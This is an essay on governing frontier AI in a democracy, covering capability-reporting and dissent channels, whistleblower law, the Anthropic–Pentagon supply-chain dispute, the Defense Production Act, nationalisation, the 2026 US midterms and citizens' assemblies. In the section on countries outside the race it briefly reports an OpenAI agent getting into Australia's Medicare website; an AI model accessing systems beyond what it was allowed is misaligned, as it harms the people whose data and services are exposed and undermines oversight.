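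Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and whenever effective computing power (which also counts gains from better algorithms) grew by a set factor. According to the paper, that factor was two in OpenAI's framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. If effective computing power grew a hundredfold, a team would report six times at a factor of two, three times at four and twice at six. Teams would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to warrant stopping the project, so that leaders had time to act.

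Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Any member of the technical staff could also have a designated colleague halt a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

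For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews a technical objection and the complainant can appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to protect the complainant's anonymity, because fear of retaliation has deterred people from using existing channels.

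Whistleblowers would have less protection than they might expect. Nobody has tested whether the law covers people who use a dissent channel. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that is hard to prove when a system has not yet harmed anyone and experts dispute its risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would protect some people who are mistaken, but investigators can dismiss their complaints, and they depend on people coming forward.

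The proposal offers less protection against abuse by leaders themselves. Capability reports would go to the project's board, selected officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk team. If the president wanted to use the system against political opponents, all of them might face pressure to keep quiet. Congress would have to pass a statute giving the board its legal authority, and the same statute could require reports to congressional committees and let staff contact those committees directly.

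A case from the intelligence agencies shows why the direct route matters. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged it urgent, so it should have reached the congressional intelligence committees within a week, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it. Congress received it in late September, only after the inspector general had told the committees it existed.

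### Whether disclosure helps rivals

Advocates of secrecy in an AI race argue that whatever a government tells its citizens, it also tells its rivals. This is sometimes true. In 1943 Congressman Andrew May, back from a tour of the Pacific, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too near the surface. The commander of the Pacific submarine force later estimated that the remark had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men, though nobody has confirmed the figure. May had learned this in a confidential briefing, so the case also counts against telling legislators more than they need to know.

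But governments also hide things from their own citizens that their enemies already know. When the United States began secretly bombing Cambodia in 1969, the people being bombed knew about it, but most of Congress did not find out until four years later. Soviet spies had likewise penetrated the Manhattan Project while nearly every legislator was still unaware of it. A country hacked by an American AI agent may also have the evidence on its own servers. In that case, an American company that conceals the attack mainly deceives Americans.

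The objection that disclosure helps rivals is strong for model weights and security details, which nobody outside the developer needs in full except auditors and, occasionally, a court. It is weak for rules about how AI may be used, because a rival gains little from learning that American police need a warrant to search a model's records, and might even copy the rule. Disclosure can also be useful because rivals are watching. If the United States wants China to believe that it will not use AI for a first strike, it has to give China some evidence.

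Capability results are the hardest case, because a test may reveal how large a lead is or which line of research has paid off. Delaying publication would address most of this concern. Cleared legislators and auditors could see the results immediately, and the public could see them a year later unless the government persuaded a court that a particular result was still dangerous. At the growth rate METR estimated in January, the task horizon would have grown almost sevenfold by then, and rivals would probably learn little from the results that they hadn't already learned from their own models.

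## How far the state may command AI companies

Disclosure laws let a government learn what AI companies are doing. A government may also want to decide what those companies build, whom they serve or who runs them. Private property and contract are themselves liberal institutions, so orders of this kind can weaken the limits on power even when each one looks sensible.

### The right to refuse

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that people can oppose a government more safely if it does not control their livelihoods. After 1947 the Hollywood studios refused to hire writers they suspected of communism, but some of those writers kept selling scripts under false names because producers still wanted good films. A state that owned every studio could have shut them out completely. The example also supports Friedman's critics, because private companies ran the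 blacklist, though under pressure from Congress.

Companies can also refuse to help a government, which protects their own customers, but one company's refusal seldom stops a programme. In 2001 the telephone company Qwest turned down the NSA's request for its customers' call records because the agency had no warrant, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Other companies complied, and the bulk collection went ahead.

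The same freedom can give great power to people the public cannot hold accountable. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to switch on his company's satellite internet service near Crimea, which Ukraine wanted for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have been right to fear a wider war, but no voter or legislature could review his decision. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that large companies hold a privileged position even in peacetime, because governments depend on them for jobs and investment.

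The case for letting a company refuse is strongest when the government can buy from someone else, because the company then controls only its own work. If the company is the only possible supplier of something the country needs, its refusal comes close to a veto over public policy.

### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorised this, so Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 55 days after the order. He returned the mills at once, and the workers struck for 53 days.

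Later courts have mostly followed the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*. He made the president's power depend on what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest, and a court will usually uphold it.
2. If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances.
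3. If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take over a plant and Truman had followed none of them. He also refused to infer a general emergency power from the Constitution, writing that its framers suspected such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

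*Youngstown* is one of the few cases in which a court stopped a wartime president in time to help the people who had sued. But it protects a company only from a president who acts without Congress. If a statute is broad enough, the same order moves from Jackson's third category to his first. The disputes over AI companies have therefore largely been about how much the existing statutes allow.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

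Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the war in Korea. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done dozens of times.

| Power | What the president may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Make a company fill defence orders before others | Under federal rules, a company may refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale or wants something it does not supply |
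| Allocation | Direct where materials, services and facilities go | Controlling the civilian market requires a finding that a material is scarce and essential |
| Finance | Lend, buy or subsidise to expand production | Congress must provide the money |
| Agreements | Let competitors plan production together | Companies join voluntarily |
| Information | Demand records and testimony | The demand must serve the purposes of the Act |

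The Pentagon uses the priority power every day. A clause invoking it appears in nearly all eligible defence contracts, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The group also says no president has invoked the allocation power since the Cold War, though the government relied on it in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. ExecutiveGov reports that Trump used the Act in 2026 to let munitions makers coordinate through voluntary agreements. In 2023 President Biden used the information power to make AI developers report their safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

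The Act no longer allows a president to take a company's property, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. It also has no provision for choosing a company's executives.

The breadth of the Defense Production Act still worries people. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, recalls that Senator Phil Gramm called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever broader definition of national defence.

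The Pentagon could probably use a priority order to get an AI company's computing time ahead of other customers. It is much less clear whether an order could make a developer drop its restrictions on use. The developer could argue that the restrictions are part of its usual terms of sale. The government could reply that it wants the same model on the same commercial terms, and that a seller has no say in how the buyer uses it. If the developer had trained a restriction into the model, the government would be ordering a new product, which the developer could say it does not supply. No court has decided these questions, although the Pentagon came close to forcing a decision in February 2026.

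### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Anthropic's model, Claude, to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

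On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the steps he was considering as unprecedented. The two threats are also hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

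Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on unrelated work. The government then issued formal designations under two statutes.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Its petition in Washington alleged that the government was punishing it for its views, lacked adequate evidence, had skipped required procedures and had exceeded its legal authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do so.

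The government mainly argues that a supplier must not dictate military policy. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complaining that the Pentagon had come to depend on a company that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and soldiers need to know that their software will work. The Pentagon also says it wants neither of the forbidden uses, and its spokesman, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal anyway.

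This is a good argument for buying from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal was not a veto. Amodei also accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and says his exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The argument is a much weaker justification for measures against the company's other business. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same distinction between rejecting a seller's terms and using powers outside the deal to punish the seller.

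The promise to stay within the law is also weaker than it sounds, because the government can change some of the rules alone. According to Reason, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department could relax that restriction by rewriting its policy. The contract also shows that one company's refusal achieves little when a competitor accepts, though the refusal did make the issue public.

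The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

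The rulings conflict less than they appear to in the table, because the courts applied different statutes to different measures. In California, Judge Rita Lin also reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on business unrelated to the Pentagon. A failed contract negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but it hardly explains those wider measures. The government had already retreated from some of them by then, as its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

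The judges interpreted similar evidence about retaliation differently. Lin relied on officials' complaints about the company's "arrogance" and on the thin official justification, a four-page memo written after two of the three measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Washington judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's long tolerance of Anthropic's advocacy and its continued interest in a deal.

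Their decision on the statute may matter more to other companies. The law covers a risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. National Law Review warns that a supplier that can send updates, or cut off a customer for not paying, might also count as a risk under this reading. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

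The majority was reasonably worried that a restriction can make software unreliable in battle even if its maker means well, and that ending one contract would not remove the software from subcontractors' systems. But if the label fits almost any software company, it no longer distinguishes dangerous suppliers from those that merely disagree with the government. The court found that Congress had authorised Hegseth's action, so Jackson's framework in *Youngstown* gave Anthropic little help. Lin, too, rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, though she found that Hegseth had broken the statute at issue in her case.

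Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

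The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ban weapons development and battlefield management, and that the Pentagon's suppliers are weapons makers. The ban he described is much broader than the two restrictions in the California record.

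Congress is better placed than a company or a defence secretary to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or for killing without human control, and it could settle both questions by statute. Contractual restrictions would then matter less, and a company that objected to the law could still decline to sell to the military.

### Nvidia's chief executive

In the United States, the president can command AI companies only with authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act allows the president to require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. In October 2023, President Biden also invoked the act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An emergency does not by itself give the president further powers. In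 Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War, and a president who tried to seize an AI company without legal authority would probably face the same objection.

Two days after that vote, The Washington Post reported that over the preceding weekend Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a website that summarised the report, the Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. One of them, an administration official, said the government could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would have cut its profits. The officials reportedly thought restoring Huang mattered for national security.

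A Pentagon official said that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputy nor the under secretary had made such a proposal. The Post could not establish whether anyone had passed the idea to Nvidia or Trump. A person familiar with the board's thinking said its members did not see the discussions as a threat. The report remains unproven, with anonymous sources on both sides.

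If officials did consider it, they had little legal basis for it. Bill Greenwalt, who studies the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that its text does not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts for this purpose. He thought export controls would have been more effective. An open order to reinstate Huang would probably have failed under *Youngstown*, because no statute lets a president choose a company's executives. Pressure disguised as military orders is harder to stop, because each order might look like a normal use of a power that Congress had granted, and Nvidia would have to prove why the government had placed it.

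Trump did not need the Act to put pressure on Nvidia's board. He telephoned one of its meetings and urged it to bring Huang back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* cites a Wall Street Journal editorial suggesting that he also assured the board that his administration would not punish the company over possible violations of export or securities law. If so, he offered not to enforce the law in exchange for a say in who runs a company.

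Courts can do little when officials press a company by telephone instead of issuing an order. Truman signed an order that the steel companies could challenge, and they wanted to. Nvidia's board says only that it received "input" from senior officials, and it has no wish to sue. Congress is better placed to act because it doesn't need a plaintiff. Huang is due to testify in December before the Senate Banking Committee, whose incoming chair, Elizabeth Warren, called his return "reckless".

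### Public ownership

Some people would end the conflict between the state and AI companies by having the state own them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold half of each large AI company. Some senior officials in the Trump administration have held preliminary talks with developers about the government taking shares.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (not the law professor Bruce Ackerman) goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wants the United States to nationalise AI companies without compensation and sees the Defense Production Act as the "lever of victory". In his view, a few untrustworthy rich men control a weapon of mass destruction. Some of their own researchers keep building it even though they think it might kill everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether those warnings are sincere or a way to raise share prices. He therefore treats control of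 AI as a question of sovereignty.

The Act does not authorize the government to confiscate property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for any property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so even half of it would have cost nearly $1 trillion.

Congress could change the Act and find the money for nationalisation. The more serious problem is that nationalisation would complete the AI industry's absorption into the security state, which Spencer Ackerman objects is already under way. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, nobody at the company could have refused Hegseth. An independent public board might have refused, but presidents can now dismiss the heads of most such bodies. A single government project would also remove the competitors that might expose its abuses.

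Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes every form of government control, including both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that markets discover which products and methods work, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and uses deserved support. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

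His warning about shareholdings is persuasive, because a government that owns part of a developer gains when the developer grows and so has a reason to regulate it gently. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

But Thierer's case relies on competition, and only a handful of companies can train frontier models. If one of them gained a decisive advantage, customers could not discipline it by switching to a competitor, and it might also be able to ignore taxes and rules. He could answer that governments should act before a company reaches that position. Regulators would then have to follow each developer's work closely, which is more government involvement than he seems to want.

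### How much regulation classical liberals can accept

Classical liberals disagree about whether preventing an AI catastrophe is among the few tasks they leave to the state.

Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI action plan, calls himself a classical liberal and says he opposes almost all AI regulation. Yet in 2026 he wrote an article with a former Biden adviser calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk. Some former allies denounced him as a traitor, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. They had a serious point, because any official can call a danger catastrophic, so an exception for catastrophes could grow to justify almost any control.

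Compact objects mainly to leaving the industry alone. Classical liberals oppose regulation partly because they fear it leads to tyranny. But many people in the industry expect AI to make a single world government possible, and some predict a permanent underclass. If they are right, leaving the industry alone would let a few companies remake society from above. Ball replied that he thinks a single world government is unlikely. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which changed people's lives without their consent but eventually improved them. He admits that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

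The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is less reassuring than it looks, because thousands of competing firms carried out that revolution and no single owner of a steam engine could have overthrown a government.

The classical liberal Friedrich Hayek offered a way to limit the exception. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he accepted general rules, such as factory laws, if governments announced them in advance and applied them to everyone in a trade. He objected to officials giving particular people orders at their own discretion. His standard would allow a duty on every frontier developer to report serious incidents, but not a penalty for one company that displeased the defence secretary. The test is less useful when an industry has only five large firms, because legislators can write a general rule with one of them in mind. It would also forbid some emergency orders that a government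 might need, such as telling one company to disconnect one model.

Reason doubts that regulation can keep up with AI, so it prefers to restrain the state through technology, with developers training their models to respect liberty and refuse to spy on citizens. This leaves open who decides what liberty requires and who controls any retraining. Under the Washington ruling, a developer that followed Reason's advice would also be doing what the majority called manipulation. It could lose the military and its contractors as customers unless the full court reverses the decision or Congress limits the statute to hostile conduct.

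## Broad participation during a race or a crisis

Disputes between governments and AI companies over how to use a model leave out most of the people the outcome will affect. Citizens can take part in four ways. They can vote. They can serve in a small group, chosen by lot, that studies a question and recommends an answer, which political scientists call deliberation. They can put pressure on those in charge through protests, strikes, petitions and donations. And they can use AI for their own purposes.

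Only voting can remove a government against its will. A citizens' panel usually only advises, and a protest works only if those in power fear the consequences of ignoring it. Access to AI makes people more capable but gives them no say in what anyone else does with it.

Michael Dickens, who expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default, distinguishes giving many people access to AI from putting one powerful system under a democratic government. Even a perfectly democratic government with sole control of a superintelligence could be illiberal, because the majority could impose its wishes on everyone else. Wide access protects minorities better, but it also equips people who want to do harm. Dickens would rather pause development, and he gives even a careful, gradual version of wide access a 1–10% chance of working.

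### Ukraine under martial law

Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and Ukrainian law forbids national elections while martial law lasts. President Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term would otherwise have ended in May 2024, and the parliament elected in July 2019 is still sitting. On 26 October 2026, parliament extended martial law to 29 January 2027 with 293 votes. UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a member who counted this as the 21st time the same parliament had voted on the matter.

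Ukraine has good reasons for the delay. Russia occupies about a fifth of the country, millions of voters are abroad, and queues at polling stations would be easy targets. In late 2025 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that only about one in ten Ukrainians wanted an election before a ceasefire. Britain also postponed its general election during the Second World War.

It is less clear what would end the suspension in Ukraine. Gândul's *Ucraina prelungeşte legea marţială şi mobilizarea generală până in ianuarie 2027* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Zelensky ruled out lifting martial law until Ukraine had security guarantees, since Russia might attack again. Politicians could argue for years over whether a guarantee is good enough, which is harder to verify than a ceasefire.

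The parliament has 450 seats by law, though many are empty. Ackerman's rule of rising majorities would by now require 80%, or 360 votes if it counted every seat. The October vote would have fallen 67 votes short, and martial law would have ended while the Russian army was still in the country. His scheme looks too strict for an invasion, even if it suits the terrorist attacks he had in mind.

Ukrainians could still protest even though they had no vote. On 22 July 2025 parliament passed a law that gave the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, control over the country's two independent anti-corruption agencies. Zelensky signed it the same day. Although martial law restricts public gatherings, thousands of people protested in Kyiv, Lviv and other cities, in the largest demonstrations against the government since the invasion. Two days later Zelensky introduced a bill to restore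 the agencies' independence, and on 31 July parliament passed it by 331 votes to none. That November the agencies exposed an alleged $100 million kickback scheme in the energy sector, and the inquiry led to the resignation of Zelensky's chief of staff.

The protesters had help from the European Union, which was paying for much of Ukraine's budget and treated the agencies' independence as a condition of membership. It is unclear whether either pressure would have been enough alone. The protesters also had an unusually easy target, a published law with an obvious remedy. If Zelensky had weakened the agencies through secret instructions, few people would have known to protest.

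### The American elections of November 2026

Most Americans already wanted more control over AI before they voted. In the September poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Most of the public therefore does not seem to share the priorities of those who would give up safety rules to win a race. But people had little faith in politicians to act for them. On AI, 39% trusted neither party, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

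The Democrats then won the House vote by 56% to 42%, the largest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). How much AI contributed is disputed. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which only 1% of voters said AI had driven their choice. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres ranked tenth of eleven issues. Yet 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. These figures are compatible, because someone can care a great deal about AI and still care more about prices.

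TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports a survey in which opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. An association remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But they asked 1,000 people in August how they intended to vote, so the survey cannot show whether data centres changed anyone's mind.

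Local ballots gave voters a more direct say. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests, and Mills notes that support for restrictions differed little between Democratic and Republican areas. Some of the measures were non-binding, and the rest mostly concerned where companies may build rather than what their models may do. Such measures can also shift the burden of data centres to people who had no vote. The Cato Institute mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

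The result gives the Democrats control of the agenda in Congress but not the power to overrule the president. They hold 260 House seats, according to Commander's *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026), and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Two House seats in Louisiana go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are the favourites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

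| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans they would need | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |

A filibuster is a delaying tactic that lets 41 senators block most bills. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that everyone votes, the Democrats stay united and Republicans win both runoffs. If the Democrats won both, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30.

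The 2019 votes on Trump's border emergency suggest how hard an override would be. Twelve Republican senators voted to end that emergency, and 14 House Republicans voted to override the veto. With as many defectors, the new Senate would reach 68 votes, one more than it needs, but the House would reach only 274, 16 short. An electoral victory this large would still not be enough to end an emergency that the president wanted to keep. The two-thirds requirement would also protect the country from a frightened majority in Congress if the president were calmer than Congress.

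Before the election Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), though he later suggested he might cooperate on healthcare. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees several ways around a veto. Congress could pass measures so popular that a veto would fail, perhaps including protection for whistleblowers. It could fund the federal centre that evaluates AI through a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate can reject nominees, and both chambers can make company staff testify under oath. Either chamber can refuse to pass new emergency powers or a law overriding state AI rules. The election therefore protects much better against new laws that weaken checks than against a president using powers he already has.

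The plans for 2027 are ambitious but unsettled. McQue reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Bernie Sanders intends to introduce several AI bills as well as his ban on superintelligence, and that Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how AI companies use personal data. Democrats have not agreed whether federal standards should replace state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. AP quotes a Georgetown University analyst who suggests aligning the bills with the White House's March 2026 framework. That might avoid a veto, but AP's list of the framework's main subjects includes child protection, electricity prices and copyright, and not dangerous frontier models.

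AP also describes a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, by the group Irreplaceable to halt all frontier AI development. The precedent is mixed. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze the next year. But Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. He and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, though historians still dispute how much the movement contributed.

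### Pressure from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers also exerted organised pressure through a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help pace AI development. Neither the government nor their employers had to act on it. The letter was useful mainly as evidence to voters that many people building these systems wanted a safe way to slow down, even though their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on the systems.

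Employees have more power when they can withhold their work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Some resigned, and Google let the contract expire, though other companies took over the work. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The employees overruled a board whose duty was to put the company's mission before profit, so employees do not always use this power to promote caution.

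Wiblin thinks that the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about the dangers of AI, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. If he is right, Coxon's resignation may have had more influence than a letter signed by a thousand researchers. Both forms of pressure will weaken as AI takes over more of the researchers' work.

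### Citizens' assemblies and public input

Citizens' assemblies are meant to show what people would think if they had time to study a question. A few governments and AI companies have tried them or a quicker online version.

| Exercise | People | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 | Recommended legalisation; 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum |
| France on climate, 2019–20 | 150 | Made 149 proposals; the president rejected three at once and parliament weakened others |
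| Taiwan on AI and online deception, 2024 | About 450 | Parliament passed a law against online fraud within about four months |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | Produced an experimental model; Anthropic later adopted one principle |
| OpenAI on its models' behaviour, 2025 | About 1,000 | OpenAI made some changes to its published rules |

None of these exercises was legally binding. Ireland's came closest, because its parliament put the main question to a binding referendum. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter", and the participants later gave his government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated the proposals.

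For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a broadly representative sample of Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution. Roughly half of it overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself. They trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

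The experiment shows that a developer can turn public opinion into training rules without making a model less capable. But Anthropic chose the question, its researchers decided how to combine the answers, and the company kept its own constitution. It added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3, and participants had no way to make the company adopt the others.

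A legislature could give such panels more weight without letting them make law. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for randomly selected assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must publicly explain why it rejects a recommendation. A similar duty could apply to recommendations on rules for the AI that government agencies use. The Taiwanese case suggests that the process need not take years, but no assembly could meet during an attack that lasts hours, so it would have to decide beforehand what people are willing to give up in an emergency.

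### Countries outside the race

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, the two countries leading the race, so they have no vote in either. Australians had no say in OpenAI's safeguards before its agent got into their Medicare website. *AGI and liberal democracy*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what middle powers in AI might do to preserve liberal democracy.

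The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging for countries whose only influence is through votes or arguments. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear powers for failing to negotiate disarmament. Two years later the International Court of Justice declined to hear the merits, and its president's casting vote decided the case against Britain on that point. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

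Some countries have more leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory they need. So far, these countries have mostly used their position to support one side. The Netherlands, for example, restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China after American pressure. It could ask for something in return, such as access for its own inspectors or prompt notice of incidents that affect its citizens. A small country that demanded this alone would risk retaliation, so the demand would be more credible if several suppliers made it together.

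### Whether the public can be trusted in a crisis

Fear changes what people accept. In September 2001, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011 only 40% thought so. Wiblin expects the public to be furious after a serious AI disaster, perhaps enough to welcome measures simply because they hurt AI companies. He therefore wants people to draft good laws beforehand. A one-year sunset clause would also help, because legislators would have to vote again after they had probably calmed down.

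But the same danger can make people more protective of their institutions. Ukrainians demanded a stronger check on their own government while they were under missile attack. Broad participation offers the least protection to unpopular minorities, such as the Japanese Americans whom the US government interned with wide public support. Such minorities need courts and fixed rights, because a bigger turnout might only enlarge the majority against them.

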